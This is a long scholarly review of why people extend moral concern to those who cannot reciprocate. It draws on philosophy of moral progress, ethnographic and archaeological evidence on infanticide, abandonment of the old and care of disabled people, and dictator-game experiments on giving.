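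A parent might reason this way about Mohamed Bzeek's foster daughter: "It would be wrong to leave my own child in pain, because pain is bad for her. Pain is just as bad for this girl. Unless there is a relevant difference between the two children, it would be wrong to leave her in pain too."

The argument depends on why the parent helps her own child. A parent who helps because pain is bad for the child has the same reason to help the girl, but one who helps because the child will support her in old age does not. Everyone can follow the rule "help those who can help you" without contradiction, even though it leaves out all those who cannot reciprocate. Consistency also does not determine how to resolve a conflict. A man who notices that he protects dogs but eats pigs can become consistent by protecting pigs or by ceasing to protect dogs.

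Persson and Savulescu (2017) argue in *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement* that rejecting race and sex as grounds for unequal treatment does not show that all humans have equal moral worth, because humans also differ in intelligence and rationality. People often cite these capacities to place humans above animals. Applying that standard consistently would give severely disabled people a lower status than other humans.

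Buchanan and Powell also consider Darwin's explanation incomplete. Like by-product explanations, it leaves open why wide concern came so late and spread only in some societies.

### The threat-sensitivity account

Buchanan and Powell (2016), in *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress*, argue that "exclusivist" morality, which restricts concern to one's own group, is a response to signs of danger from outsiders, including hostility, infectious disease and competition for scarce resources. They compare it to the armour of some water fleas, which grow spines and a helmet only if they detect chemical traces of predators in the water where they develop. The armour slows the fleas down and uses energy, so they do better without it where there are no predators.

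Hostility to outsiders could also deprive early human groups of trade, marriage and alliances with their neighbours. Suppose a group gains 2 by being open to peaceful neighbours but loses 18 if those neighbours attack. If the chance of attack is p, openness is worthwhile when 2(1 − p) is greater than 18p, which means p is below 10%. A group that could adjust to the danger would do better than one that was always hostile or always open. Buchanan and Powell compare this flexibility to a dial, since moralities can be inclusive in some respects and exclusive in others.

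When people face little threat, they can use what Buchanan and Powell call "open-ended normativity", the capacity to examine their norms and change their behaviour, even when the change reduces their biological fitness. Low threat alone does not make people inclusive. Buchanan and Powell cite research linking exclusivist attitudes to dogmatism and fear of uncertainty, so frightened people may be less willing to examine their assumptions. Wealth also makes sharing with strangers less of a sacrifice, and markets and courts give strangers safe ways to deal with one another.

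The British campaign against slavery shows how reasoning and sympathy can work together when a country has become richer and safer and many more of its people can read. Opponents of slavery arranged speaking tours by freed slaves to refute the claim that Africans were not rational enough to have natural rights. They also sent artists under false pretences to draw the conditions on slave ships, and supplied clergymen with ready-made sermons. The campaign partly supports Singer's argument, since many people already accepted natural rights and had to learn that the reason for them applied to slaves. But slaves could work, speak and rebel, so the campaign's success does not show that the same methods would extend moral status to beings who can do none of these things.

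Institutions can then sustain a norm that few people feel strongly about. A disability law obliges taxpayers to contribute whether or not they feel sympathy, and officials can deliver care without feeling it for each person who needs help. Buchanan and Powell describe this as economising on sympathy. It helps explain how Los Angeles County could pay for a girl whom most residents had never heard of.

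They describe inclusivist morality as a "luxury good", meaning that it is likely to be widespread and stable only in favourable conditions. It can erode if harsh conditions return, or if enough people believe they have. Leaders who would benefit from that belief have a reason to spread it. Protection that depends on security could therefore fail during a war or an epidemic, when people who cannot look after themselves need it most.

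In a review of the book, Michael Brownstein and Daniel Kelly (2019) object that it gives explicit reasoning too large a role. They think abolitionists could succeed only after norms and informal institutions had evolved over thousands of generations, as people copied some practices and dropped others. On this view, reasoning is one of several sources of new norms. This seems right about the spread of wide moral concern, but theorists of cultural evolution must still explain why people found these particular norms worth copying. Buchanan and Powell make the same point about conformity, which can spread a norm only after it has become common.

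### Comparisons between countries

Corey Fincher and Randy Thornhill reported in 2012 that people in countries with more infectious disease tend to be more ethnocentric and hostile to foreigners. This fits the idea that security increases concern for outsiders, but countries with more disease also tend to be poorer and to have weaker governments, so the correlation does not show whether disease, poverty or weak government matters. The finding also concerns attitudes to other groups of people, most of whom can reciprocate.

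Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2010) compared how people in different societies played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other player refuses. People from societies with more developed markets made fairer offers to strangers. Buchanan and Powell take this as evidence that institutions shape moral responses. However, the player who receives the offer can reciprocate, because he can punish a stingy partner by refusing.

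Surveys of helping fit the account less well. The Charities Aid Foundation's World Giving Index reports the share of people in more than a hundred countries who say they helped a stranger in the past month. Buchanan and Powell cite the 2013 edition, in which nearly half said they had, as evidence that wide concern is real. In the 2016 edition, the rates were highest in Iraq and Libya, both then at war, where about eight in ten people said they had. War leaves more strangers in need, and the survey does not record whether the strangers belonged to the helper's own group. Still, the result suggests that danger does not necessarily stop people from being kind to strangers. Security may matter more for accepting a general rule that covers everyone than for helping a stranger nearby.

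### Animal protection and animal farming

Animals allow a clearer test of the account because they did not campaign for their own protection and could not threaten anyone who refused it. Buchanan and Powell trace the change in attitudes to the growth in productivity that began in Britain and western Europe in the mid-eighteenth century. The timing of the first laws fits this account, since the British Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle, horses and sheep in 1822. Since 2009 a European Union treaty has required member states to give full regard to animals' welfare in areas such as farming and research because they are "sentient beings".

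Animal farming expanded over much of the same period. According to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, people now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, about ten times as many as in 1961. That number does not by itself show how farmers treat the animals while they are alive. But Persson and Savulescu think nobody could seriously claim that breeding and killing billions of animals for food in the European Union is consistent with full regard for their welfare. They regard such laws as part of an official morality that differs widely from what people do.

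Buchanan and Powell reply that the denial of basic civil rights in many countries does not disprove a global trend towards those rights. Persson and Savulescu answer that this confuses how far a norm has spread with how well people follow it where they have accepted it. The distinction matters here because much of the gap lies inside rich and peaceful countries, where the threat-sensitivity account predicts the most concern. Prosperity may have made people readier to accept that animals matter, but it also let more of them buy meat.

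The laws still need an explanation, because their supporters gained no obvious material advantage and farmers and taxpayers bore the expense. But the choice of which animals to protect suggests that reasoning was not the only influence. Some countries have banned research on great apes, while the main federal law on laboratory animals in the United States excludes rats, mice and birds bred for research. A rule based on the capacity to suffer would not exclude rats. People may feel less for rats than for apes, and laboratories use so many rats and mice that including them would impose a much larger burden.

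### Whether safety leads only to trade

In *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement*, Persson and Savulescu (2019) accept that safety reduces hostility but deny that it is enough to produce concern. Buchanan and Powell themselves say that self-interest probably governed how people treated outsiders for most of human history. If people stop fearing outsiders, self-interest gives them a reason to deal with those who have something to offer. In the earlier example, if the neighbours had nothing to trade, the gain from openness would fall from 2 to 0, even if the chance of attack were zero. The group might leave such neighbours alone, but it would not help them.

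Persson and Savulescu also argue that the theory seems to rule out the wide morality it sets out to explain. Buchanan and Powell call altruism and exclusivism "two sides of the same adaptive coin", and hold that favouritism towards one's own group changes less with circumstances than hostility to others does. If altruism always remains tied to the group, removing hostility leaves that favouritism in place. Buchanan and Powell can answer that people can accept a rule that protects everyone without feeling equal sympathy for everyone, and that institutions can make up for the missing sympathy.

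Persson and Savulescu reply that laws threatening punishment can make selfish people contribute, but voters who care little about the global poor or future people are unlikely to support such laws. They also reject the idea that incentives for cooperation could extend concern to future people, because cooperating with them is impossible even in principle. Heath would dispute this, though the chain of support he describes did not protect distant generations from hidden harms.

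Their own view is that altruism can outlast the conflicts between groups that produced it. It can spread to outsiders who bring benefits, but that would not help those who cannot reciprocate. People can also extend it by imagination. Many people who vividly imagine another's pain want it to stop, and they can choose to imagine it. Fear, disgust and contempt discourage them from trying, so greater security would help by removing these obstacles. Persson and Savulescu think this may not be enough, and they recommend research into drugs and other biomedical ways to strengthen altruism.

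### Sauer's objection

*Moral progress*, a review of the subject, reports that most of the recent discussion has been about evolutionary conservatism, the view that human nature sets narrow limits to moral inclusion. Buchanan and Powell wrote their book largely to refute this view. Sauer (2019), in *Butchering Benevolence Moral Progress beyond the Expanding Circle*, argues that they concede too much to it. Poor and violent societies need inclusion most urgently, but if inclusion is a luxury good, it is least likely to develop there, and the conservatives would be right about those societies.

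The objection is strong for persecuted minorities in societies at war. It applies less well to farm animals, because rich countries raise so many of them in intensive conditions, without protection, even though people there have the security that is supposed to make inclusion possible.

One of the two ways Sauer proposes around the limits of sympathy is to change what disgusts people. Disgust varies greatly between cultures and can fade within a generation, so people could lose their revulsion towards disabled people without first becoming more altruistic. They can also acquire disgust for moral reasons, as when someone who morally objects to meat comes to find its smell repellent. But in that case the moral objection came first. And people who no longer avoided a paralysed man out of revulsion would still need a reason to feed him.

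His other proposal is to design institutions that do not depend on moral motives. In a market, bakers feed strangers to earn a living, and in an election, politicians who want power have to serve many voters. Both depend on people having money or votes to offer. Oxen and people who will be born two centuries from now have neither, so such institutions could protect them only if buyers or voters already wanted them protected.

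### Where the motive comes from

Singer's kind of reasoning needs some concern to start from, though not much. A parent who thinks her child's pain matters because of what it is like for the child has a reason that applies to other children, and perhaps to pigs. If she also dislikes being inconsistent, she may come to care about beings for whom she felt nothing before. But someone who values others only as partners can reason just as consistently and never come to care about those beings. Persson and Savulescu note that some people, psychopaths in particular, seem to feel no noticeable concern even when shown the most vivid depictions of suffering. More information or a better argument would probably not change that.

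Some philosophers think that reason alone can motivate moral concern. On their view, anyone who fully understands what suffering is like has a reason to prevent it, and a rational person would act on that reason. Buchanan and Powell's evidence cannot settle whether this is true, because everybody in their examples already cared about at least some of their parents, children or friends.

Institutions can create moral concern in people who did not have it. A child who grows up where schools include disabled pupils and the law forbids cruelty may come to care about inclusion and preventing cruelty without having worked out an argument for either. Sauer similarly expects people who live under well-designed institutions to become more cooperative. But the first supporters of a school or law that protects beings who cannot reciprocate must have had another reason to want it. Later generations who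 lose that concern can also repeal the law.

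## Infanticide, killing of the old, and care of disabled people in the record

Evidence from anthropology, history and archaeology shows that many societies have allowed parents to kill newborns or families to abandon the old, mostly where care was a heavy burden. It also shows that some people who could do little or nothing for others survived for years with help. These findings do not completely fit either the view that care for dependents is a fixed part of human morality or the view that people help only where they expect something back. If the first were true, people in nearly every society would care for dependents whatever their circumstances. If the second were true, people would do less for the sick and the old, and less for all dependents in hard times.

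### Why parents killed newborns

In the 1980s the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson studied infanticide in 60 societies from the Human Relations Area Files, the archive that Curry and colleagues later used to test morality-as-cooperation. They found reports of infanticide in 39 societies, and for 35 of these the records described the circumstances. Most of the 35 recognised more than one reason for infanticide, and Daly and Wilson counted 112 reasons in all.

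In 21 of the 35 societies, parents might kill an infant because it was deformed or very ill. About half of the 112 reasons for infanticide concerned the difficulty of raising a child who might be healthy, such as when the mother had twins, no husband, or an older child who still needed her milk. Another 20 concerned paternity, as when a husband believed the child was not his.

Health and scarcity both mattered, then, much as kin selection would predict. Suppose a mother gives birth while her first child is still nursing. If she nurses only the older child, he has an 80% chance of growing up, so she can expect 0.8 surviving children. If she nurses both, each has a 35% chance, and she can expect 0.7. If a grandmother's help raised each child's chance to 55%, the mother could expect 1.1 by nursing both. But if the newborn were so ill that its chance was only 10% even with this help, she could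 expect only 0.65 by nursing both, and would again do better to nurse only the older child.

Quillette's *Burying a Child* (2018) describes a case from Kim Hill and Ana Magdalena Hurtado's research among the Ache of Paraguay. A man named Kuchingi told them that his mother had killed his newborn brother because Kuchingi was still small. Others had warned her that she would not have enough milk for Kuchingi if she kept the baby.

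Neither boy could repay his mother at the time. She gave up one dependent child for the sake of another, so her decision is poor evidence that she was indifferent to those who could not reciprocate. The same is true of the other cases in which parents had too little food or help. These cases show that care had limits and that parents put some dependents ahead of others.

The Ache also commonly killed infants who were ill, deformed, fatherless, or orphaned. A healthy orphan might have become as useful an adult as anyone else, but he had lost the parents who protected him by proxy.

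Nautilus reports that mothers who kill an infant for lack of support are most likely to do so within a day of birth. In a study it cites of 110 Italian mothers who killed 123 of their children between 1976 and 2010, the women who killed newborns had no mental disorder. The timing fits the offspring-care account if nursing and holding a baby strengthen the mother's attachment, as exposure to pups does in rodents. But a woman who has hidden her pregnancy also has a practical reason to kill the baby immediately.

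Daly and Wilson's figures count accepted reasons for infanticide, and a society that accepted a reason may rarely have acted on it. They point out in *Killing Children* that ethnographers seldom recorded how often infanticide happened. They name one outstanding exception, Bugos and McCarthy's study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia and Paraguay. Ayoreo women were less likely to kill a newborn as they grew older, which again fits kin selection, since an older woman has fewer chances of another child.

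### Disabled infants in Greece and Rome

The common belief that the ancient Greeks routinely killed disabled infants or "exposed" them (abandoned them outdoors or in a public place) rests on a few texts. Plutarch, writing around AD 100, describes Spartan elders inspecting newborns and rejecting the weak and deformed. He attributes the custom to the lawgiver Lycurgus, who may not have existed and would have lived some eight centuries earlier. Aristotle recommends a law against rearing deformed children, which suggests that some Greeks did rear them.

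Sneed (2021), in *Disability and Infanticide in Ancient Greece*, argues that these passages reveal little about what Greeks did. She finds other evidence that parents, midwives and physicians made great efforts to help infants born with impairments, and concludes that killing them was neither required by law nor typical. The medical treatise *On Joints*, for instance, explains how to treat clubfoot in the very young. Some infants' graves contain small bottles with spouts, which Archaeology's *Did the Ancient Greeks Practice Infanticide?* (2021) links to feeding babies with cleft palates.

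A child with a clubfoot or a cleft palate could grow up to work and raise a family, so parents who expected a return would also have had reason to help. A more informative example is the skeleton of a baby from Athens who had severe hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid that enlarges the skull. The baby lived for several months and needed a great deal of care. Sneed told the magazine that people kept giving this care until the child died.

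She also told it that there was no evidence of Greeks killing disabled infants. This point is weaker than it sounds, because an abandoned newborn would rarely leave remains that an archaeologist could identify. Her published conclusion, that the practice was not typical, requires less evidence.

Cicero mentions a provision in the Twelve Tables, Rome's earliest law code, for killing a badly deformed child, and Seneca treats the practice as ordinary. But Romans also exposed healthy babies. In a letter from Egypt in 1 BC, a man tells his pregnant wife to keep the child if it is a boy and expose it if it is a girl. Strangers picked up some exposed babies and raised them, often as slaves. Self-interest could therefore save a healthy infant, but it gave a slave owner less reason to raise a severely disabled one.

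Disabled people who survived infancy may have fared better. National Geographic's *Did the ancient Romans really abandon people with disabilities?* describes six people who seem to have died in a cistern while fleeing an earthquake. One was disabled, and the researchers think another may have been helping that person escape, though the position of the bodies is not enough to confirm this.

### Non-contribution as a reason of state

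Nazi eugenicists cited the supposed Greek custom as a precedent. Between 1939 and 1945 the regime killed more than 200,000 people with disabilities or mental illnesses. Among themselves, officials openly justified the killings on the grounds that the victims did not contribute. Nazi propagandists had called such people "useless eaters" and calculated what each cost the taxpayer. Doctors selected victims using forms that recorded what work each patient could do.

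Some families protested or took their relatives home. In August 1941 the Catholic bishop of Münster, Clemens August von Galen, condemned the killings in a sermon. He called them murder under God's law and German law, and warned his listeners that if the state could kill unproductive people, neither they in old age nor soldiers who came home disabled would be safe. Hitler halted the central programme that month, but doctors and nurses went on killing patients less openly until the end of the war.

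Galen's warning was an insurance argument. All his listeners could become old, and he gave them reason to doubt that the regime would stop at killing disabled people. The argument could persuade only people who expected to be weak one day. His sermon also made a moral claim that did not depend on anyone's prospects, so the reaction cannot show whether the warning or the moral claim moved people.

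The victims lived in a rich country whose hospitals had fed and housed them for years, so scarcity alone does not explain their deaths, although the regime used the war to argue that Germany could not spare the beds. Buchanan and Powell's theory, in which leaders can make people less inclusive by persuading them that they are under threat, allows for this.

### Support and abandonment of the old

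Unlike infants, old people have usually contributed a great deal already. If gratitude or a rule of standing protected everyone who had contributed, old people would be safe however frail they became.

In the 1980s the anthropologist Anthony Glascock tested how far this was true, again using a sample of 60 societies from the Human Relations Area Files. He coded treatment of the old as supportive or non-supportive, and separately marked treatment that hastened death, such as killing, abandonment or the withdrawal of food. The files had enough information on about 40 of the societies, and he found death-hastening treatment in roughly half of those.

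He coded many societies as both supporting old people and hastening their deaths, because they treated two groups of old people differently. They supported and often honoured those who were still active, and directed the death-hastening treatment at those who had become decrepit. Having helped others in the past did not protect a person who could no longer do anything. This is evidence that support depended on expected return, and against any simple rule of repaying past help.

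Abandonment of the old that is limited to famines is weaker evidence against insurance. In the example of Ada and Ben, support takes 3 units from a worker and benefits the old person by 10. In a famine, the same food might save a child, so the loss from giving it to the old person might rise to 15. People deciding in advance, without knowing who would be frail when food ran out, could then prefer a rule that excused them from supporting the old during famines.

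According to iiab.live's *Senicide*, an encyclopedia article, the Inuit rarely left old people to die except during famines, and the last known case was in 1939. The article also lists a Japanese custom of leaving old women on mountains, but the evidence for it is legend. It says that killings of old people in Tamil Nadu, India, are illegal but reportedly still occur dozens or hundreds of times a year. If the reports from Tamil Nadu are right, the killing of old people doesn't require famine or a nomadic life.

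The Ache were hunter-gatherers who moved camp constantly, and the need to travel seems to have mattered as much as food in how they treated the old. Hill and Hurtado learned that bands left behind old men who could not keep up. One man told them that he had killed old women, including some he called aunts, even though they were kin and had spent their lives in the same band.

The Ache later settled on reservations, where people brought food to neighbours who were ill. *Calculated or caring?* (Spikins, Needham and colleagues, 2018) reports that the Ache look after old hunters most willingly if the men were trusted and generous. Looking after someone who cannot walk takes much less effort if nobody has to carry him to a new camp every few days. But missionaries and government officials, who opposed the killings, arrived at about the same time as the Ache settled, so the change may have had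 more than one cause.

### People who could not have survived alone

Ethnographers mostly had to rely on what people told them about the past, but a skeleton can provide direct evidence that a disabled person lived for years. The strongest such case is a young man known as M9, who died nearly 4,000 years ago at Man Bac in northern Vietnam. Oxenham, Tilley and colleagues (2009), in *Paralysis and severe disability requiring intensive care in Neolithic Asia*, concluded that he was born with a disorder that fused the bones of his spine, probably Klippel–Feil syndrome. The disorder paralysed at least his lower body, and perhaps all four limbs, in childhood.

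He lived for at least another decade, most probably unable to do anything for himself. Somebody had to bring him food and water, and turn and wash him to prevent pressure sores and infections. Tilley and Oxenham, in *Survival against the odds*, infer that his community looked after him continuously. The skeleton is incomplete, so the diagnosis may never be certain, but the case for care depends on the paralysis and how long he lived with it.

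M9's carers could not expect him to work for them later, and he had lost the use of his limbs as a child, before he could contribute as an adult. He may have been good company, and his carers may have been relatives. Hamilton's rule would not favour even a mother's care for him, but attachment formed before his paralysis could explain it.

Romito 2, an adolescent from a cave in southern Italy, had more to offer the people around her. She was buried more than 12,500 years ago in the embrace of an adult, Romito 1. She was about 110 centimetres tall, with very short forearms and lower legs. Fernandes, Llanos-Lizcano and colleagues (2025), in *A 12,000-Year-Old Case of NPR2-Related Acromesomelic Dysplasia*, extracted DNA from both skeletons and found that she had two copies of a rare variant of the NPR2 gene, which affects bone growth. Romito 1 was also short and seems to have carried one copy.

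DNA analysis showed that both were female and first-degree relatives. Archaeology's *Genetic Study Identifies Disease in 12,000-Year-Old Remains* (2026) calls them mother and daughter, but Fernandes and colleagues say they could have been sisters. Romito 2 would have had trouble walking long distances and using her elbows and hands. But she lived until late adolescence on much the same diet as others in the cave, so the group apparently did not cut her share when food was short. Her ability to do some kinds of work and the presence of a close relative who could help her could both explain her survival.

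Any care that the child from Cova Negra in Spain received is harder to explain by what the child contributed, but the child's condition is also harder to diagnose. Conde-Valverde and colleagues worked from one fragment of the temporal bone, which contains the inner ear. They compared its malformations with those found in several syndromes and ruled out all but Down syndrome. They compare the child with a wild chimpanzee with Down syndrome that lived for 23 months. Its mother had help from an older daughter, and it died after the daughter stopped helping.

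Rohrlach and colleagues, in *Cases of trisomy 21 and trisomy 18 among historic and prehistoric individuals*, searched DNA from 9,855 ancient people and found that none of those with Down syndrome had lived past 16 months. Many babies with Down syndrome have heart defects that nobody could then repair, so these early deaths are not evidence of neglect. If the Cova Negra child's diagnosis of Down syndrome is right, living for six years was remarkable by comparison.

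The bone came from a disturbed, undated layer that also contained some later tools, so Conde-Valverde and colleagues had to identify the species from the shape of the inner ear. Their statistical test gave a 94% probability that the child was Neanderthal. A later study, *Bony labyrinth morphology reveals deep population history and isolation among Homo sapiens*, found 13 modern humans with unusual and possibly diseased inner ears that resembled those of Neanderthals. The Cova Negra child was the only Neanderthal in the sample whose inner ear fell within the range of these 13. The child could therefore have been a modern human whose malformation looks like a Neanderthal trait, although the cochlea, another part of the inner ear, also has Neanderthal proportions. The child would have needed care from others whichever species it belonged to.

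### Whether survival proves compassion

Dettwyler (1991), in *Can paleopathology provide evidence for “compassion”?*, objected to inferring compassion from the survival of disabled people, and used Romito 2 as one of her examples. Someone with a serious impairment may still gather food, mind children or make tools, so their survival does not show that others supported them. All societies also feed members who produce little, including healthy small children. Others might also have fed a disabled person while despising or mistreating them.

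Her best-known example was Shanidar 1, a Neanderthal man from Iraq who lived to at least 35 and perhaps 50. He had lost his right forearm and hand, walked with a limp, and had a facial injury that probably damaged the sight in one eye. Archaeologists long cited him as proof that Neanderthals looked after their disabled companions.

Trinkaus and Villotte (2017), in *External auditory exostoses and hearing loss in the Shanidar 1 Neandertal*, accept part of Dettwyler's objection. Wild apes manage with one eye, and those that lose a hand in a snare can still climb and forage, so neither injury alone proves that Shanidar 1 had help. They argue instead from the bone growths that had blocked his right ear canal and most of his left. Because he was nearly deaf and also slow, he would have been easy prey for large carnivores if he had lived alone.

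Shanidar 1's companions tolerated him and probably helped him, but a self-interested group might have done as much. A deaf man is safer just by sleeping near people who can hear, and they lose almost nothing by letting him stay. He could also have used his good arm to scrape hides, or watched children.

David DeGusta made a similar objection about a Neanderthal jaw from France whose owner had lost nearly all her lower teeth. Science News' *Care-Worn Fossils* reports that he found wild monkeys and apes that had survived as much tooth loss and bone disease, and nobody supposes that other apes fed them. Trinkaus and Villotte answer that she also had a severe infection throughout the jaw, which would have made eating much harder than missing teeth alone.

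Spikins and colleagues think two other Neanderthals from France received care that no calculation of future benefit would justify. One of them, La Ferrassie 1, was a man of 40 to 55 with a lung or heart disease that had been affecting his bones for 2 to 14 months when he died. He would have become too weak to hunt or forage, and later perhaps to move far. His companions had seen illness before and would eventually have realised that he was dying. They may have kept feeding him even so, though Gurven and colleagues' model of food sharing gives people no reason to feed the terminally ill.

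However, he had spent decades as a working member of the group, so the villagers' rule of feeding the dying if they had once fed others could explain his care. M9 is the better case against Dettwyler, because his paralysed limbs left him unable to support himself, and careless help could not have kept him alive for ten years. Her last point still holds, since a diligent carer can also be resentful, and resentment cannot be detected from a skeleton.

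### What each kind of record misses

Archaeologists can recognise care only when it kept someone alive long enough for their bones to show it. A disabled child abandoned in the first week of life leaves either no skeleton or one that looks like any other newborn's. The archaeological record therefore overstates how often people cared for disabled people. Ethnography may understate it, because visitors were more likely to record that a people killed their old than that they fed them.

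Many impairments also usually leave no trace in the skeleton, including blindness from disease, most intellectual disabilities and mental illness, so nobody knows how prehistoric groups treated people who had them. The Partial Historians' *Special Episode* (2021) notes that Sneed's research has mostly concerned impairments visible in human remains.

Archaeologists have found no Neanderthal whose leg injury clearly left him unable to walk at the time of his death. Erik Trinkaus once took this as a sign that groups abandoned older people who could not keep up. Spikins and colleagues reply that most well-preserved skeletons come from caves that are hard to climb to. People who could not walk may have lived and died on lower ground, where bones seldom last.

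Written accounts of infanticide and killing of the old often came from missionaries, traders and colonial officials, who repeated what neighbouring groups or old men had told them. Some had reason to portray the people they governed as cruel, and their informants could have reason to deny a practice that the new authorities punished. Hill and Hurtado's evidence is better because they interviewed people who had taken part, but these people were remembering events from years before.

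Coding these accounts requires further judgment. If a mother kills a sick twin in a hungry year, an ethnographer may record only one reason, and a coder will then count only that one. "Deformed" may cover both a baby with an extra finger and a baby who could not have lived a week. Glascock's category of non-supportive treatment ranges from ridicule to killing, so the figure for death-hastening treatment is more useful than his broader totals.

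The three cross-cultural studies also drew on much the same material, but each looked for something different. Curry and colleagues found praise for family loyalty, which they took to include care for frail relatives, and Glascock found that families in about half of the societies he could code hastened some old people's deaths. Both findings can be true, because people may think it good to look after a frail mother and still accept that her son may stop in some circumstances.

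### Which mechanisms the pattern favours

Treatment of dependents varied with health, age, mobility and food, which rules out a fixed disposition to care for every dependent regardless of the burden. Expected return explains much of this variation, especially among newborns and the decrepit old. It does not explain the care given to M9 or to the baby with hydrocephalus in Athens, and it probably does not explain the care given to the dying man at La Ferrassie.

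An account that combines parental feeling with limits on what carers can bear fits both sets of cases better. Carers would become attached to particular people and keep helping them even when they could expect nothing in return. They would stop when helping one person endangered others, and they would find it easiest to refuse care to a newborn to whom nobody was yet attached. But the account is so flexible that it is hard to refute, and it can explain why the aunts of healthy adults were killed in a band that had known them for life only by saying that the burden was too great.

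The evidence cannot distinguish parental feeling from other explanations for the care of disabled people. Neanderthal groups may have consisted largely of relatives, as genetic work on 13 people from El Sidrón in Spain suggests. Among the prehistoric cases discussed here, the only companion whose relationship to a disabled person is known is Romito 1, who was her mother or sister. Spikins and colleagues also raise the possibility that carers gained the trust of people who watched them, but graves don't preserve evidence of gossip or gratitude. If geneticists found from ancient DNA that people like M9 often had no close relatives in the cemeteries where their communities buried them, kinship would become a less likely explanation, though the relatives might simply be buried elsewhere.

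Almost all the prehistoric cases also involve members of the carers' own group. They are evidence that people looked after some companions who could not repay them, but they do not show whether those people would have thought they owed anything to a disabled stranger.

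## What dictator games measure in people and in language models

Experimenters can limit the chance of repayment by controlling who meets whom, what each person knows and what anyone can do afterwards, whereas archaeologists cannot tell from a skeleton whether a carer hoped for anything in return. To study generosity without repayment, experimenters usually use the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money and the other must accept the division. The recipient cannot return a gift or punish a mean one, so giving looks like concern for someone who cannot reciprocate. But small changes in the rules greatly alter how much people give, and the recipient is usually a healthy adult who could repay a favour outside the experiment.

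### From two options to a standard game

In 1986 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economists Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked students whether they would split $20 equally with another student or keep $18 and give $2. Three quarters chose the equal split (List, 2007, *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*). But a student who wanted to give $7 could only give $10 or $2.

In 1994, Robert Forsythe and colleagues tested whether fairness or fear of refusal explains why people often offer close to half in the ultimatum game. In their dictator game, people could give any amount of real money to another player, who could not refuse it. If fairness were the whole reason, people would have given as much as in the ultimatum game. They gave less, about 20% on average, but still more than the nothing that pure self-interest predicts.

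In 2011, Christoph Engel combined the results of more than a hundred papers and found that dictators gave 28% on average. About 36% gave nothing, 17% gave exactly half and 5% gave everything, so those who gave anything gave about 44% on average. Many people seem to follow a simple rule, either keeping all the money or sharing it equally.

### What changes how much people give

In an ordinary dictator game, the recipient doesn't know who the dictator is, but the experimenter can usually see what each dictator gives. In 1994, Elizabeth Hoffman, Kevin McCabe and colleagues ran a version in which the experimenter couldn't see this either. Each dictator took an envelope of banknotes and blank slips to a private corner, kept as many of the notes as they wanted and replaced them with slips, so that every sealed envelope felt equally thick. A few envelopes had held only slips from the start, so nobody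 could blame a particular person for an envelope without money. Under this "double-blind" procedure, 64% of dictators gave nothing and only 8% gave $4 or more out of $10.

In a 1996 article excerpted on the teaching site EconPort, Hoffman, McCabe and Vernon Smith argue that people bring their experience of repeated dealings and their concern for reputation into the laboratory. The wording of the instructions can affect how cut off they feel from ordinary life. Later experimenters have disagreed about how much the double-blind procedure itself matters. Gary Bolton, Elena Katok and Rami Zwick found no effect of anonymity in 1998, and neither did Franziska Barmettler, Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder in 2012.

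Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman kept the double-blind procedure in 1996 but changed the recipient. Dictators gave an average of about 11% of the money to an anonymous student and 31% to the American Red Cross. Nobody could see who gave in either case, so reputation does not easily explain the difference. People gave more when they thought the money would do more good or the recipient deserved it more.

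People can still give to charity for reasons other than the gift's effect. In another experiment, researchers kept the total a charity would receive fixed by reducing their own contribution by a dollar for every dollar a participant gave. The charity gained nothing from a gift, yet about 57% of participants gave, and the average was 20% of their money. They may not have fully believed or understood the arrangement. If they did, they were giving for the satisfaction of it, which economists call "warm glow".

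The option to take money has one of the largest effects. List gave dictators and recipients $5 each and gave dictators another $5 to divide. In a second version, dictators could also take $1 from the recipient, and in a third they could take up to $5. A fourth group had the same options as the third, but both players had first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

| What the dictator could do | Share who gave | Average transfer to the recipient |
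|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, with earned money | 6% | −$1.00 |

The share of dictators who gave fell by half once they could take a dollar. Results like this are hard to explain if people care only about how much each player ends up with, because a dictator who prefers giving $1 to giving nothing should still prefer it when a more selfish option is added. List suggests that people infer from the options what the experimenter expects of them. Giving nothing looks entirely selfish when it is the least generous option, but restrained when people could take $5.

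Nicholas Bardsley had found something similar in 2005, with dictators who could give up to seven units or take up to two. But Engel's analysis found no significant effect of an option to take. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an online record of replications, reports that Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann re-examined Engel's data in 2014 and confirmed most of his conclusions, but found that the option to take substantially reduced giving.

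List's dictators were not purely selfish either, since many who could take $5 took less. When the players had earned their money, 66% of dictators neither gave nor took. They seem to have recognised the other person's right to keep what that person had earned, which is closer to respect for property than to concern for someone in need. In a study by Todd Cherry and colleagues (2002), about 95% of dictators gave nothing when they had earned the money and no one could identify them.

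Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes (2006) offered dictators $9 to leave a $10 game. If they left, the recipient would never learn about the game. Someone who cared only about the amounts would have no reason to leave, because a dictator who stayed could keep all $10, or keep $9 and give $1. About a third of people left anyway. Almost nobody left in another version, where the recipient would not learn about the game even if the dictator stayed. The dictators who left apparently wanted to avoid disappointing the recipient, and were content to give nothing to someone who wasn't expecting any money.

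Other dictators avoid learning what their choice does. Kuang, Dana and Weber report in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* that people become significantly less generous when they can leave the consequences uncertain. In the basic version, a dictator could take $6 and leave the other person $1, or take $5 and leave $5, and 74% chose the equal split. In the hidden version, the $6 option was equally likely to leave the other person $1 or $5, and the dictator could find out which by clicking a button. Nearly half did not click. When the $6 option left the other person $1, 38% chose the equal split. In 2023, Linh Vu and colleagues combined the results of similar experiments with more than 6,000 participants in total. They found that 40% avoided the information, and that generous choices were about 16 percentage points less common when people could avoid it than when everyone had it.

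People can avoid learning how their choices affect beings who cannot reciprocate. A shopper can easily avoid finding out how a farmer kept a pig, and a voter can avoid finding out what a waste dump will do in two centuries. Neither the pig nor the people living then can tell them.

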